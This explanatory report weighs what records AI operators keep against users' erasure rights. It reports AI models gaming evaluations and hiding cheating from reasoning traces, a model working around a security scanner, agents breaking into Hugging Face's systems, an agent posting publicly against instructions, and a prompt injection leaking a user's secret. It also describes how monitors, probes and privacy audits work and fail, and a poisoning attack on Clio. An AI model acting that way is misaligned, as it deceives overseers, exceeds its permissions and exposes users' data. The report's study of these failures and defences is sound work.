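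OpenAI's obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, but it kept some data dating from April to September 2025 because the newspaper was still asking for it. The period probably starts in April because chats that users deleted then were still within the 30-day limit when the order arrived in May. OpenAI said it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. In October it also said it would not give the stored data to the newspaper or the court "at this time".

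A separate dispute concerned chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order requiring the company to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified conversations, according to *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI*. De-identifying any message that names its author would again require changing the text.

The two orders show that it matters when an operator erases data, because a court can stop a future deletion but can't restore data already erased. Customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had no stored prompts to preserve. The order could have covered Ana's chat in the weeks between her clicking "delete" and OpenAI erasing it.

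Most requests for chats are much narrower. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) reports that The Washington Post found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years. The real number is probably higher, since much lawsuit evidence never becomes public. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and police, over four times as many as a year earlier.

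Chats can also pass to another company. Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, often about personal matters. In November 2026, its users' chat logs became part of a sale under Chapter 11, the US procedure for reorganising bankrupt companies. An *AI Weekly* item from EPIC, a US privacy group, put the number of users at 20 million. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at EPIC, said bankruptcy lets a company escape its privacy obligations "free of charge".

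US bankruptcy law restricts some sales of personal information. If a company's privacy policy forbids it to pass personal information to outsiders, a sale must follow the policy or get the court's approval. Before approving a sale that breaks the policy, the court must appoint an ombudsman to examine the effect on customers, as happened when the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025. This restriction doesn't apply if the policy already allows transfers in a sale, as many policies do. The law also defines personal information mainly as names, contact details and payment numbers, and covers other facts only in connection with these. A seller might therefore argue that chats without account details, or their embeddings, fall outside the definition.

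In the EU, a buyer of the data takes on the GDPR's obligations, so a user there could send it an erasure request. Getting her data erased would be harder if the buyer received only embeddings and no account numbers, because it could reply that it can't tell which embeddings are hers. To help the buyer find them, she might have to send it the message she wanted erased.

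## Which records do oversight and safety monitoring need?

Suppose Ana's assistant can send the emails it writes. It emails her manager the request to move from night shifts to day shifts, and mentions her epilepsy. Ana wants to know why it disclosed this, and the operator needs to know whether the same thing could happen to other users. They may never find out if the operator has already erased her instructions, the memory entry and the reasoning trace.

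Companies often give safety as a reason for keeping records, but safety work includes at least four tasks, which need different records for different lengths of time.

| Task | Records it needs | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking harm as it happens | The current session, plus the trace or hidden states if the monitor reads them | Until the check is finished |
| Finding patterns across sessions | Prompts, replies and actions from many sessions, linked by account; sometimes only times and scores | Usually days or weeks |
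| Investigating an incident | Instructions, permissions, actions and their results, the model version and, if possible, the trace | Until someone notices the incident and explains it, which may take months |
| Letting an outsider check the developer's account | The monitoring software and its settings, figures on what it covers, and a sample of its decisions | Until the assessment is over |

### Blocking harm as it happens

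A live monitor can discard what it reads as soon as it reaches a decision. The cheapest kind is a probe, a small classifier that reads hidden states. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the standard way to build one. Developers label a set of examples, collect the model's hidden states for them at one layer, and train a logistic regression classifier:

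score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, and the classifier learns the weights w and the constant b. If h is (2, 1), w is (0.5, 1.5) and b is −2, then w · h + b = 1 + 1.5 − 2 = 0.5, and the score is 0.62. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would flag this token. It can then overwrite the hidden state and keep only the score, or keep nothing.

Hidden states are useful to a monitor because they contain information that may not appear in the model's output. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that there is a clear internal signal when a model cheats to get a high score on a task, and that probes can detect it in real time. Training such a probe requires examples, but developers can make them in their own tests instead of saving users' conversations.

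Probes make mistakes, so companies often use them to decide what to examine more closely. According to *AI safety at the frontier*, a January 2026 digest of safety research, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described systems in which a language model reviews whatever a probe flags. Anthropic's probes use every layer and assess the prompt and reply together, while Google DeepMind's probe uses one middle layer and only the prompt. Both systems screen for customer misuse, such as seeking help with weapons or cyberattacks.

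The number of false alarms affects how much harmless text an operator stores. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe flags 90% of harmful exchanges and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million exchanges, it flags 90 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. The second model reviews only these 10,089 exchanges, but 99% of them are harmless. An operator that stores everything the probe flags would keep nearly all of those harmless exchanges for no good reason. It could avoid most of this by storing only the exchanges that the second model also flags.

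For an AI agent that works for days, the monitor needs a longer record. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that each of an agent's steps can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something the user would never have approved. OpenAI paused internal use of one such model after it took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not predicted. The company then added a monitor that reads the whole session so far and can pause the work and alert the user. This monitor needs the agent's earlier actions only until the session ends.

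### Finding patterns across sessions

Some misuse can be detected only by comparing several conversations. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026) gives the example of someone developing malware over many chats. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI's existing checks cover one session at a time. The new system, Private Safety Processing, uses an AI agent to look for patterns across sessions. OpenAI receives a signal about the suspicious activity but not the conversations, and may then ask the customer for more context.

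Cross-session monitoring requires something to store the conversations, or a detailed summary of them, until the agent has made the comparison, even if OpenAI never holds the conversations itself. The same is true of Anthropic's system that uses the customer's own cloud account. That system became available in November 2026, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026).

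Claude Help Center's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* says that Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models did not affect personal accounts, because the company was already keeping their inputs and outputs for safety. Anthropic says it monitors business customers too, partly because criminals sometimes steal a customer's login details and such theft is hard to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour.

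An operator can do some of this work without the text. A stolen login may show up as an unusual number of requests, activity at odd hours or use of unfamiliar tools, and a log of times and tool names would be enough to detect these signs. Safety scores can show that one account sets off a classifier every day, but not whether two suspicious requests are parts of the same project.

Scores are also little use for finding problems nobody has thought of, because each classifier looks for a danger its developers already know about. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find and diagnose unexpected misbehaviour from users' responses to it. If Ana wrote, "I never told you to mention my epilepsy", her complaint would reveal a mistake that a classifier for violence or self-harm would miss. This method needs both the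 assistant's reply and the user's next message. Once the operator understands the problem, it can keep a description and erase the conversations.

### Investigating an incident later

Investigators can't later read data that a live monitor discarded. The most useful records are usually of what people told the system and what it did. In one incident that OpenAI described in July 2026, a model was working on a public benchmark for training small language models. Its users had told it to post its results only in the company's Slack chat, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The action log shows the public post, but to explain it, an investigator also needs the users' instruction and the text the model read while working.

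The same goes for Ana's email. A log entry such as "send_email, 21:14" would show only that the assistant sent something. The investigator would need the text of the email to see that it revealed her epilepsy, her original request to see that she hadn't asked for that, and the prompt that the software assembled to see that it included a memory entry about her health. The trace might then show whether the model overlooked the words "employer not informed" or decided that the manager needed to know.

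Rerunning the assistant is a poor substitute for these records. OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. But OpenAI warns that a model may not repeat an action in a replay, because its output is partly random and the reconstructed environment is imperfect.

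Hidden states are different, because an investigator can usually compute them again. If the operator has kept the complete text of a session and the exact version of the model, it can feed the text back in and get almost the same hidden states, apart from small rounding differences. Storing them would also take a lot of space. For Ana's 15-token message in a model with 40 layers, and with 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes in each hidden state, the calculation is:

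15 × 40 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 4,915,200 bytes

The hidden states take nearly 80,000 times as much space as the message, which is 62 bytes. They are worth storing mainly when an operator expects to lose access to the model or when the investigator won't have the weights. Someone with the weights can often reconstruct the prompt from a full set of these states, so the states are not a privacy-friendly replacement for the text.

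It is hard to predict how long investigators will need these records, because a user might notice a wrong email the same day, while fraud can take years to discover. Incidents can also involve more than one company. Goodfire recounts that in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. Investigators of such a case must match records from many agents and at least two organisations, so each record needs a reliable timestamp and some way to tell which agent acted.

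Good logs alone don't give the affected person a way to get a mistake corrected. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reviewed 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Records of the agent's activity were clearly visible in 37 of them, a way to recover from a wrong action in two, and a way for people to challenge an action in one. These counts don't show how common such procedures are, because Shi and DiFranzo chose technically detailed sources and companies may have unpublished procedures.

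Shi and DiFranzo also point out that different people need different parts of the record. A developer may need every step, while someone affected by an action may need to know only what the action was, who authorised it, which organisation is responsible and how to get it corrected. Ana's manager, for example, doesn't need to read her reasoning trace to report that he received information he shouldn't have.

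### How much does a reasoning trace add?

The best-known argument for monitoring traces comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model can do only so much computation in one pass through its layers. On a hard task, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the trace serves as its working memory. If a harmful plan takes that much reasoning, part of the plan should appear in the text. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to, although Korbak and colleagues consider this less dependable evidence.

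Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested monitors on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, 2025). A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of the cheating, and one that also read the reasoning trace caught 95%. More recently, the long-running model that OpenAI paused in 2026 worked around a security scanner in one session and openly stated that aim in both its trace and its comments to the user.

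The main objection is that a trace may not reflect what led the model to its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. A trace that doesn't mention a factor is therefore weak evidence that the factor had no influence.

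This objection is less damaging when the misbehaviour requires a lot of reasoning. A model can use a hint without writing out any reasoning, but a complicated plan is harder to carry out that way. The objection matters a good deal for Ana's email, because mentioning her epilepsy takes no planning. The trace might contain a tidy explanation that had little to do with why the model mentioned it. An investigator should check the trace against the prompt and the actions, which show directly what the model received and did.

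Training can also make traces less informative. When Baker and colleagues penalised their model for writing about cheating, it kept cheating but its trace showed far fewer signs of it. Training a model to keep personal data out of its reasoning might also make it harder to monitor, if the model gets better at controlling what it writes in its trace. Puerto and colleagues did this kind of training with instructions about style and format, which is a much milder intervention than Baker and colleagues' penalty. Removing personal data from a stored copy of the trace avoids the risk because it doesn't change how the model reasons.

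The case for reading traces is stronger than the case for keeping all of them. A monitor can read Ana's trace while the model is working and then discard it. If developers keep traces, they can later find out what the monitor missed and run a better monitor on old sessions. They could do much of this by keeping only the traces from test sessions, flagged sessions, and a small random sample of the rest.

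### What does OpenAI monitor inside the company?

AI companies use agents internally to write code and run experiments, and monitor these agents in case they act against their instructions. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four automated layers. Probes on hidden states come first, followed by a language model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates further, and a more extensive automated investigation. People then respond to what the system finds. *Rogue AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the probes check every token the model writes and pass on anything worrying.

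OpenAI also monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The first layer could work without storing anything. But OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents, so it must have kept enough of those sessions to run them through the monitors again. It also audits current internal traffic so that finding the monitors' failures doesn't depend on the monitors themselves.

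Comparing a monitor with staff reports is a less demanding test, because a monitor can pass it and still miss whatever employees overlook. In a LessWrong discussion of OpenAI's earlier post *How we monitor internal coding agents*, one commenter noted that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported, and more, but called this a low bar.

These records raise fewer privacy problems than customers' chats do, because they come mostly from employees' instructions and the company's own code, and the company can tell its staff that it monitors the agents. They can still contain personal data, such as when an agent works on a customer's complaint, and employees have privacy rights too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal and external use separately. Inside the company, OpenAI tests models' alignment and watches their behaviour closely, while for external use it aims to protect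 against both misuse and misalignment at scale. So a good reason to keep a complete record of an internal agent's work doesn't necessarily justify keeping Ana's conversation.

### What does an outside assessor need to see?

Outsiders can't tell from a developer's statement alone whether it monitors all its agents. For three weeks in the summer of 2026, one employee each from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's internal monitoring. They wanted to know what share of the agents' activity it covered, and whether an agent could disable or undermine it. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the pair had access to the company's code, internal documents, and the monitors' prompts and settings. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers, and gave OpenAI a 61-page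 report.

None of this material consists of users' conversations. An assessor can measure coverage from session counts alone, by comparing the number of sessions that agents ran with the number that the monitor checked. If 950 of 1,000 sessions appear in the monitor's records, coverage is 95%. The number of sessions run has to come from a source other than the monitor, or the missing sessions won't show up.

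To check whether the monitor makes good decisions, the assessor also needs a sample of sessions with the monitor's verdicts, including sessions it judged harmless. The sessions can come from internal work or simulated attacks. But if the developer makes claims about how well it detects misuse by customers, tests on internal agents are only indirect evidence, and the assessor may have to see some customer sessions.

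Assessors can have such access without being given a copy. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in a secure environment on its own premises, with rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Oversight may also need records of who looked at what. According to The American Bazaar, Anthropic lets only a small group of approved staff review the customer data it retains for safety, and says it records every review in a log the reviewers can't alter. An outsider could use that log to check whether the company followed its own access rules, without reading the conversations.

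### What must operators log under the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act has logging rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and some police work. A general assistant like Ana's isn't normally high-risk, but a system her employer used to allocate work based on employees' behaviour or personal traits would be.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These must include events relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the organisation that uses it monitor its operation. The Act largely leaves the provider to work out which events those are.

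It is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their face or other physical features. Their logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. These logs therefore contain personal data.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system. Both requirements apply unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

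None of the three articles mentions reasoning traces, embeddings or hidden states, or requires a complete copy of every prompt and answer. For the work-allocation system, a log might record the time, the system version, a reference to the input data, the decision, and any change a manager made. A provider might need to log more if these records weren't enough to identify risks, but it would have to justify the addition under one of the purposes in Article 12.

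These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, EU legislators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including employment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An operator that keeps such logs for six months therefore can't yet cite these articles as its legal reason for doing so.

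### What will US prosecutors ask?

On 3 December 2026, the US Department of Justice (2026) announced a nine-page memorandum from Attorney General Todd Blanche that guides prosecutors in evaluating how well companies prevent and detect crimes involving AI. The memorandum uses the term "Super Intelligence", but Robinson (2026) points out in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that the definition covers many ordinary business systems.

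One suggested question for prosecutors is whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its AI system did, and of the human instructions, decisions, warnings and actions around it. Robinson imagines an agent that changes the price in a supplier's contract, emails the supplier and places the order overnight. If the deal led to a criminal investigation, prosecutors would want to know the agent's instructions and who was responsible for overseeing it. Other suggested questions are whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

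Under the memorandum, prosecutors should examine choices such as zero data retention and ask whether they were reasonable given the risks and whether the company kept other evidence. A company with zero data retention can still keep a full record in its own systems, as the epilepsy charity does. The choice would be much harder to defend if the company let an agent sign contracts and kept no record anywhere.

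The Justice Department's memorandum "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular way of keeping records, according to a passage quoted in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). A company therefore doesn't violate the memorandum by deleting prompts or by not keeping reasoning traces or hidden states. Unexpected behaviour by an AI system also doesn't, by itself, make a company criminally liable.

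It can still influence what companies keep, because prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to bring charges. The memorandum says that detecting a problem in time to fix and report it can be strong evidence that the programme worked. A cautious lawyer might therefore conclude that it is safer to keep everything, which is more than the test of reasonableness requires. Under that test, a company could explain that it keeps detailed records for an agent that makes payments and few for one that suggests recipes. Robinson considers it an open question how prosecutors will treat companies that delete records to comply with privacy law.

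### When does safety monitoring conflict with erasure?

A live monitor is easy to reconcile with Ana's right to erasure, because it can read her message, trace and hidden states before the assistant answers and then keep none of them. An assessor who examines monitoring software, or tests it with invented conversations, doesn't need her data.

Monitoring across sessions creates a limited conflict. If the operator needs two weeks to compare conversations, Ana's has to remain readable for that long, either by the operator or by whoever holds the data for it. After that, the operator no longer has this reason to keep it unless the comparison found something. If a policy fixes the period in advance, the operator can also tell her when the text will be gone.

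Investigations are harder to reconcile with erasure because nobody knows beforehand which sessions will matter. Suppose Ana deletes her conversation on Monday, the operator erases every record of it on Tuesday, and on Friday her manager asks why the assistant sent him her medical information. The operator can no longer answer him. Keeping every conversation for a year would solve this problem, but users whose assistants did nothing wrong would also have to wait a year for their deleted conversations to be erased.

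The conflict is smaller for conversations in which the assistant only talks. Ana's first question about telling her employer had no effect on anyone else, so an operator has little reason to keep it for an investigation. The email did affect someone else, so the operator could keep a record of it for longer than the earlier chat. The two records can't be completely separated, though, because a memory from the first conversation partly explains the email.

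After the email, Ana herself might come to want the operator to preserve the evidence so that she can complain. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, if an organisation no longer needs someone's data but that person needs it for a legal claim, they can ask the organisation to keep it and stop using it for most other purposes.

An operator in the EU can't cite the US memorandum to refuse a person's erasure request, because the memorandum creates no legal duty, under EU or national law or otherwise. Once the AI Act's logging rules apply, the operator could justify keeping a high-risk system's required log for six months, but not a trace that isn't needed for that log.

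## Can an audit trail work without readable personal data?

To explain why Ana's assistant told her manager about her epilepsy, an investigator has to establish that the assistant put a private fact into an email to someone who wasn't meant to see it. The investigator doesn't need to know that the fact was epilepsy or that the user was Ana. The operator could keep a log of the mistake for months at much less risk to Ana if it left out her name and diagnosis.

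In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a similar mistake, in which an AI agent handles the wrong customer's records.

### Finding the fault without knowing the customer

The researchers built three data-processing workflows with invented customers and introduced seven types of fault, such as changed amounts, incomplete reads and a filter set to the wrong customer. The main test had 240 runs, 210 of them faulty. Each run produced a log of the request, the tool calls and the data. Software prepared several versions of the log for sharing. A diagnostic program read each version and could propose changes to the workflow's settings. Another program applied the changes to a copy of the workflow, reran the copy and checked the output. Separately, an attacking program tried to pick the requested customer from a list of 32.

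In one run, the workflow should have returned 64 records belonging to customer A but returned 16 belonging to customer B. Setting the filter to "the customer in the request" repairs this. A program can choose that repair without identifying A, as long as it can detect that the records belong to a different customer.

Two of the versions keep that comparison but remove the identities. One replaces the data with comparison facts, such as "none of these records belong to the requested customer". The other uses consistent pseudonyms, replacing each customer's identifiers with a code that stays the same throughout one run and changes in the next. More conventional versions remove anything that looks like an email address or account key, or delete the fields that normally identify a customer. Scrubadub and Presidio are open-source tools that detect personal data, used here with their default settings.

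| Version of the log | Correct output after repair, of 210 faulty runs | Customer singled out, of 240 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 210 | 65 |
| Pattern-based redaction | 140 | 225 |
| Identifying fields deleted | 140 | 221 |
| Scrubadub | 210 | 153 |
| Presidio | 184 | 202 |
| Counts, settings and errors only | 115 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 |
| Consistent pseudonyms | 210 | 0 |

Conventional redaction did badly at both supporting diagnosis and protecting personal data. It removed the identifiers that the diagnostic program needed to compare, but in the example it left an encoded copy of A's email address in a notification, which the attacking program decoded. The original log looks safer than the redacted ones only because of how the test defines success. The original log exposed the requested customer in all 240 runs, but it often exposed other customers too, and the attacker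 could not tell which of them the request was about. Redaction removed many of the other names, which made the requested customer easier to identify.

The comparison facts had an advantage in this test because the researchers had designed them and the diagnostic program around the same types of fault. They therefore tried a second, independently written program on 42 other faulty runs. It got the right output in all 42 with the original log or pseudonyms, in 39 with comparison facts, and in 28 with either kind of conventional redaction. In two of the three runs where it failed with comparison facts, the log left out a setting that the program needed.

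Those losses suggest that the main weakness of comparison facts is that someone has to choose the comparisons before the original data is gone. For Ana's email, a useful log might record that the recipient was her employer, that the prompt included a memory marked "employer not informed", that she hadn't asked the assistant to share it, and that the email contained it. An investigator could find the fault from these four facts, but an operator that hadn't anticipated this mistake would not have recorded them. The study mostly compared account numbers and amounts, but deciding whether an email reveals a health condition takes a language model, which can be wrong.

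Pseudonyms keep more of the original, so they can help with faults nobody foresaw, but they also leave more for a reader to recognise. "Person 1 has epilepsy; Person 2 not informed" would mean little to a stranger, but Ana's manager would know who it was about.

### What counts and codes still give away

In every version of the log, an attacker who knew how many records each customer had could compare those numbers with the row counts. This singled out the requested customer in 97 of the 240 runs, whichever of the study's 15 formats the exporter used. When Xu and colleagues deleted seven counters from the version with comparison facts, the attack failed in every run and the first diagnostic program still made all its repairs. They did not repeat this test with the second program.

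Times can identify people in the same way. If a log with no names shows that an assistant emailed a manager at 21:14, the manager can look in his inbox and see who it was.

Pseudonyms can also let someone link several logs to the same customer. The researchers measured this as the chance that two logs from the same customer and input look more alike than two unrelated logs, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In one workflow, the score was 0.96 for pseudonyms that changed with every run and 0.66 for comparison facts. For codes that stayed the same across runs, it was 1.00 in all three workflows. An operator that looks for misuse across sessions wants these links and would lose some of its monitoring if it removed them.

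The zeros in the table apply only to the attacks in the study. The researchers wrote the pseudonym software for the same forms of identifier that the attacking program searched for. They didn't test an attacker who uses a language model or outside information other than the record counts. The data was synthetic, and changing a few settings could repair every fault. Real conversations contain free text, in which a person's job, illness and town may identify them without an account number.

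### Keeping the text only with consent

An operator can also leave most text out of its logs unless users agree to have it kept. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that does this for scientists who use AI agents to run large computations. The platform always records how many tokens each user's agents consume, how long tool calls take and which model answered. It keeps prompts, replies and the inputs to tools only for users who have opted in.

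An introductory tour asks each user to consent or decline, with neither answer selected in advance. If the software can't read the setting, it treats the answer as no. Each record includes the user's choice, and the central collector removes the text from any record without consent. This second check catches programs still running with an old setting.

The platform can diagnose many technical failures without the conversation. When a reconstruction of black hole images failed twice, an agent found from the error report and job logs that some software packages were missing. It rebuilt them, and the next run succeeded. The equivalent records for Ana's assistant would show that the email tool ran normally. The fault was in the email's text, which the operator could not examine unless Ana had consented to keeping it. The usage figures are also personal data, because the platform records them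 for each user.

An operator can also store a monitor's scores instead of hidden states. If a monitor reads Ana's 15-token message and stores one 2-byte score per token, the log grows by 30 bytes, compared with 4.9 million bytes for the hidden states. The scores show the monitor's results and when it produced them, though they may also reveal the message's subject. If the operator later gets a better monitor, it can't run that monitor on the stored scores.

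OpenAI's Private Safety Processing sends the company only a safety signal. No one can check whether that signal was right unless the conversation was kept. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the customer can store it, or OpenAI can store it encrypted with keys the customer controls.

### Summaries of many conversations

Some questions are about users in general, such as whether a new kind of misuse is spreading. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to answer such questions without staff reading conversations. A language model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details. The software turns the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters. It discards clusters with too few users or conversations, and a larger model writes a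 title and short description for each of the others. Finally, a model checks the descriptions and removes any that contain private information.

In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. It also helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam. Its final descriptions revealed no private information in an audit of 5,000 real conversations, but Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their privacy protections have no mathematical guarantee.

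*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed, on a local copy of Clio, how an attacker could exploit this. Suppose the attacker knows Ana's age, her sex and one of her symptoms, and that Clio discards clusters of fewer than 50 conversations. The attacker writes 49 copies of a chat that mentions those details and contains a hidden instruction to name the disease in the cluster's description. If Clio groups Ana's chat with the 49 copies, the cluster has 50 conversations, so Clio keeps it, and the description may name her illness.

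With Claude models and 1,000 other chats, the attack found the right disease for 34% of invented patients, compared with 22% for guessing from the known details alone. A stricter version, which answered only when a description named a disease, gave an answer for 17% of the patients and was always right. The attack became less effective as the number of chats grew. When the attacker knew five symptoms, it extracted the disease from 26% of the targeted chats among 1,000 others, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Across four families of models, the final privacy check approved all 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease, and gave more than half of them the top privacy rating.

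Anthropic considers the attack impractical against the real system, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the company analyses a random sample, announces the sampling period only afterwards, and has staff review every description before outside researchers receive it. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the published descriptions and could not.

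Random sampling makes it harder for an attacker to use planted conversations. If the system analyses one conversation in 1,000, an attacker has to plant about 49,000 chats to expect 49 in the sample, and Ana's own chat has only a 0.1% chance of being there. But Annamalai and colleagues point out that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn about a study's design in advance, and that the London audit didn't consider such an attacker. The audit is therefore good evidence about someone who only reads the results, but provides little evidence about someone who plants conversations.

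Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the output, gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on guessing what attackers will do. Even at a weak setting, a version of Clio with this protection reduced the share of the attack's answers that were right from 100% to 48% with Claude models. The protected system also covered fewer topics. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) combines differential privacy with protected hardware.

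None of these summaries could explain Ana's email, because they describe groups rather than individuals. For safety work, Anthropic runs a different version of Clio whose results can be traced to individual accounts, according to its *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*. Only a few authorised staff can see those results. The summaries help staff decide which accounts to investigate, but the company still needs readable records to investigate those accounts.

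### Keeping text briefly and restricting who reads it

An operator that needs the text can keep most conversations for a short time and only selected ones for longer. Suppose an assistant handles a million conversations a day. If the operator keeps them all for two years, it holds 730 million. If it keeps each one for 30 days, and one flagged conversation in 1,000 for two years, it holds 30 million recent conversations and 700,000 older ones, about 4% of the 730 million.

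The result depends on what triggers the longer hold. A classifier for violence or cyberattacks would not flag Ana's email, so the operator would also need a rule that holds a short record of every email, payment or other action with outside effects. The rule also needs an end date, or the operator could use it to keep everything.

Access can also be tiered, since different people need different parts of a record. Shi and DiFranzo recommend linking those parts with one identifier per action. Ana's manager could then report the email by its identifier, and an auditor could find the matching entry without searching through her other conversations.

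Who the reviewers work for also matters. TechRadar reports that under Anthropic's system for business customers, which stores monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account, flagged issues go to the customer instead of Anthropic's staff. Customers in regulated industries had asked for this. But if Ana used the assistant through a work account, someone at the company she hadn't told about her epilepsy could review a flagged conversation.

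OpenAI's system doesn't cover personal ChatGPT accounts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Even when a customer has zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that appear to show child sexual abuse so they can be manually reviewed and reported.

### Letting software read what staff cannot

Confidential computing is meant to let software read text while hiding it from the people who run the machines. The software runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the processor isolates from the rest of the computer and from its administrators. The processor signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Before sending anything, a user's device can compare that fingerprint with the one for the published, audited version.

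An agent still has to send some information out, such as search queries and emails. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues propose that nothing derived from a user's data should leave the protected area until the software has recorded exactly what it is sending, to whom and why. The user can read these records later, and the system is designed so that the operator can't remove or change one without the user noticing.

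In the demonstration, a user tells an agent a secret and later asks for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contains a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address. The agent obeys and mentions only the opening hours in its answer, but the declaration shows the user what the agent sent. She asks the provider to investigate without revealing the secret. A second agent, running inside the protected area, reads the saved messages and reports that the web page caused the leak.

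This is close to what Ana needs. Her declarations would include the full text of the email, and an investigating agent could report that the assistant had used a memory marked as private, without naming the illness. On a benchmark with many calls to outside services, recording the declarations made tasks take only 0.44% longer.

However, the text still exists, because the investigating agent needs the saved messages and the declarations are further copies of whatever left the system. The operator has to find and erase both when Ana deletes her data. Shiina and colleagues also leave out attacks that infer protected data indirectly, for example from timing. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that researchers have demonstrated several such attacks on trusted execution environments.

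*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) applies the same hardware to outside audits. An auditing program reads a company's raw files inside the protected area and signs a record of its questions and the answers. The design can't prevent the company from planting instructions in the files to mislead the auditor, but it fixes the files' fingerprints before the audit begins, so the attempt would leave permanent evidence.

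### Proving that nobody changed a record

An investigator who is allowed to read a record needs to know that the operator hasn't edited it since the incident. A hash can show this. On the day of Ana's email, the operator computes a hash of the log entry and deposits it somewhere the operator can't alter, such as a public log. Months later, the investigator hashes the entry again and compares the two hashes, which won't match if even one character has changed. The deposited hash is called a commitment, and the outsider who holds it never sees the entry.

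*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) acknowledges that a commitment shows only that a record existed by a certain time and that any later change would be detected. The record could have been false from the start, and the operator could have left out other records.

A plain hash can also reveal a short or predictable record. A nine-digit number, such as a US social security number, has only 10⁹ possible values, so an attacker can hash each one until the result matches the commitment. At a million hashes a second, that takes at most 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If the field records only whether a user has epilepsy, the attacker needs at most two attempts.

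The remedy is to add a long random value, r, before hashing:

commitment = hash(r, record)

If r has 256 bits, an attacker who doesn't know it would have to try about 10⁷⁷ values to test a single guess at the record, which isn't feasible. The operator has to keep r secret and store it with the record, because the investigator needs both to check the commitment. When Ana deletes the record, the operator can destroy r too, and the remaining commitment no longer helps anyone guess what she wrote.

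Once the original record is gone, its hash no longer helps an investigator, because the record can't be recovered from the hash. Commitments make the surviving records more trustworthy, but they can't replace records an operator has erased.

They do allow an operator to erase part of a log without casting doubt on the rest. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), each row of a log of agents' actions contains a hash computed from the previous row's hash, the row number and the decision:

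hash of row n = hash(hash of row n − 1, n, details of row n)

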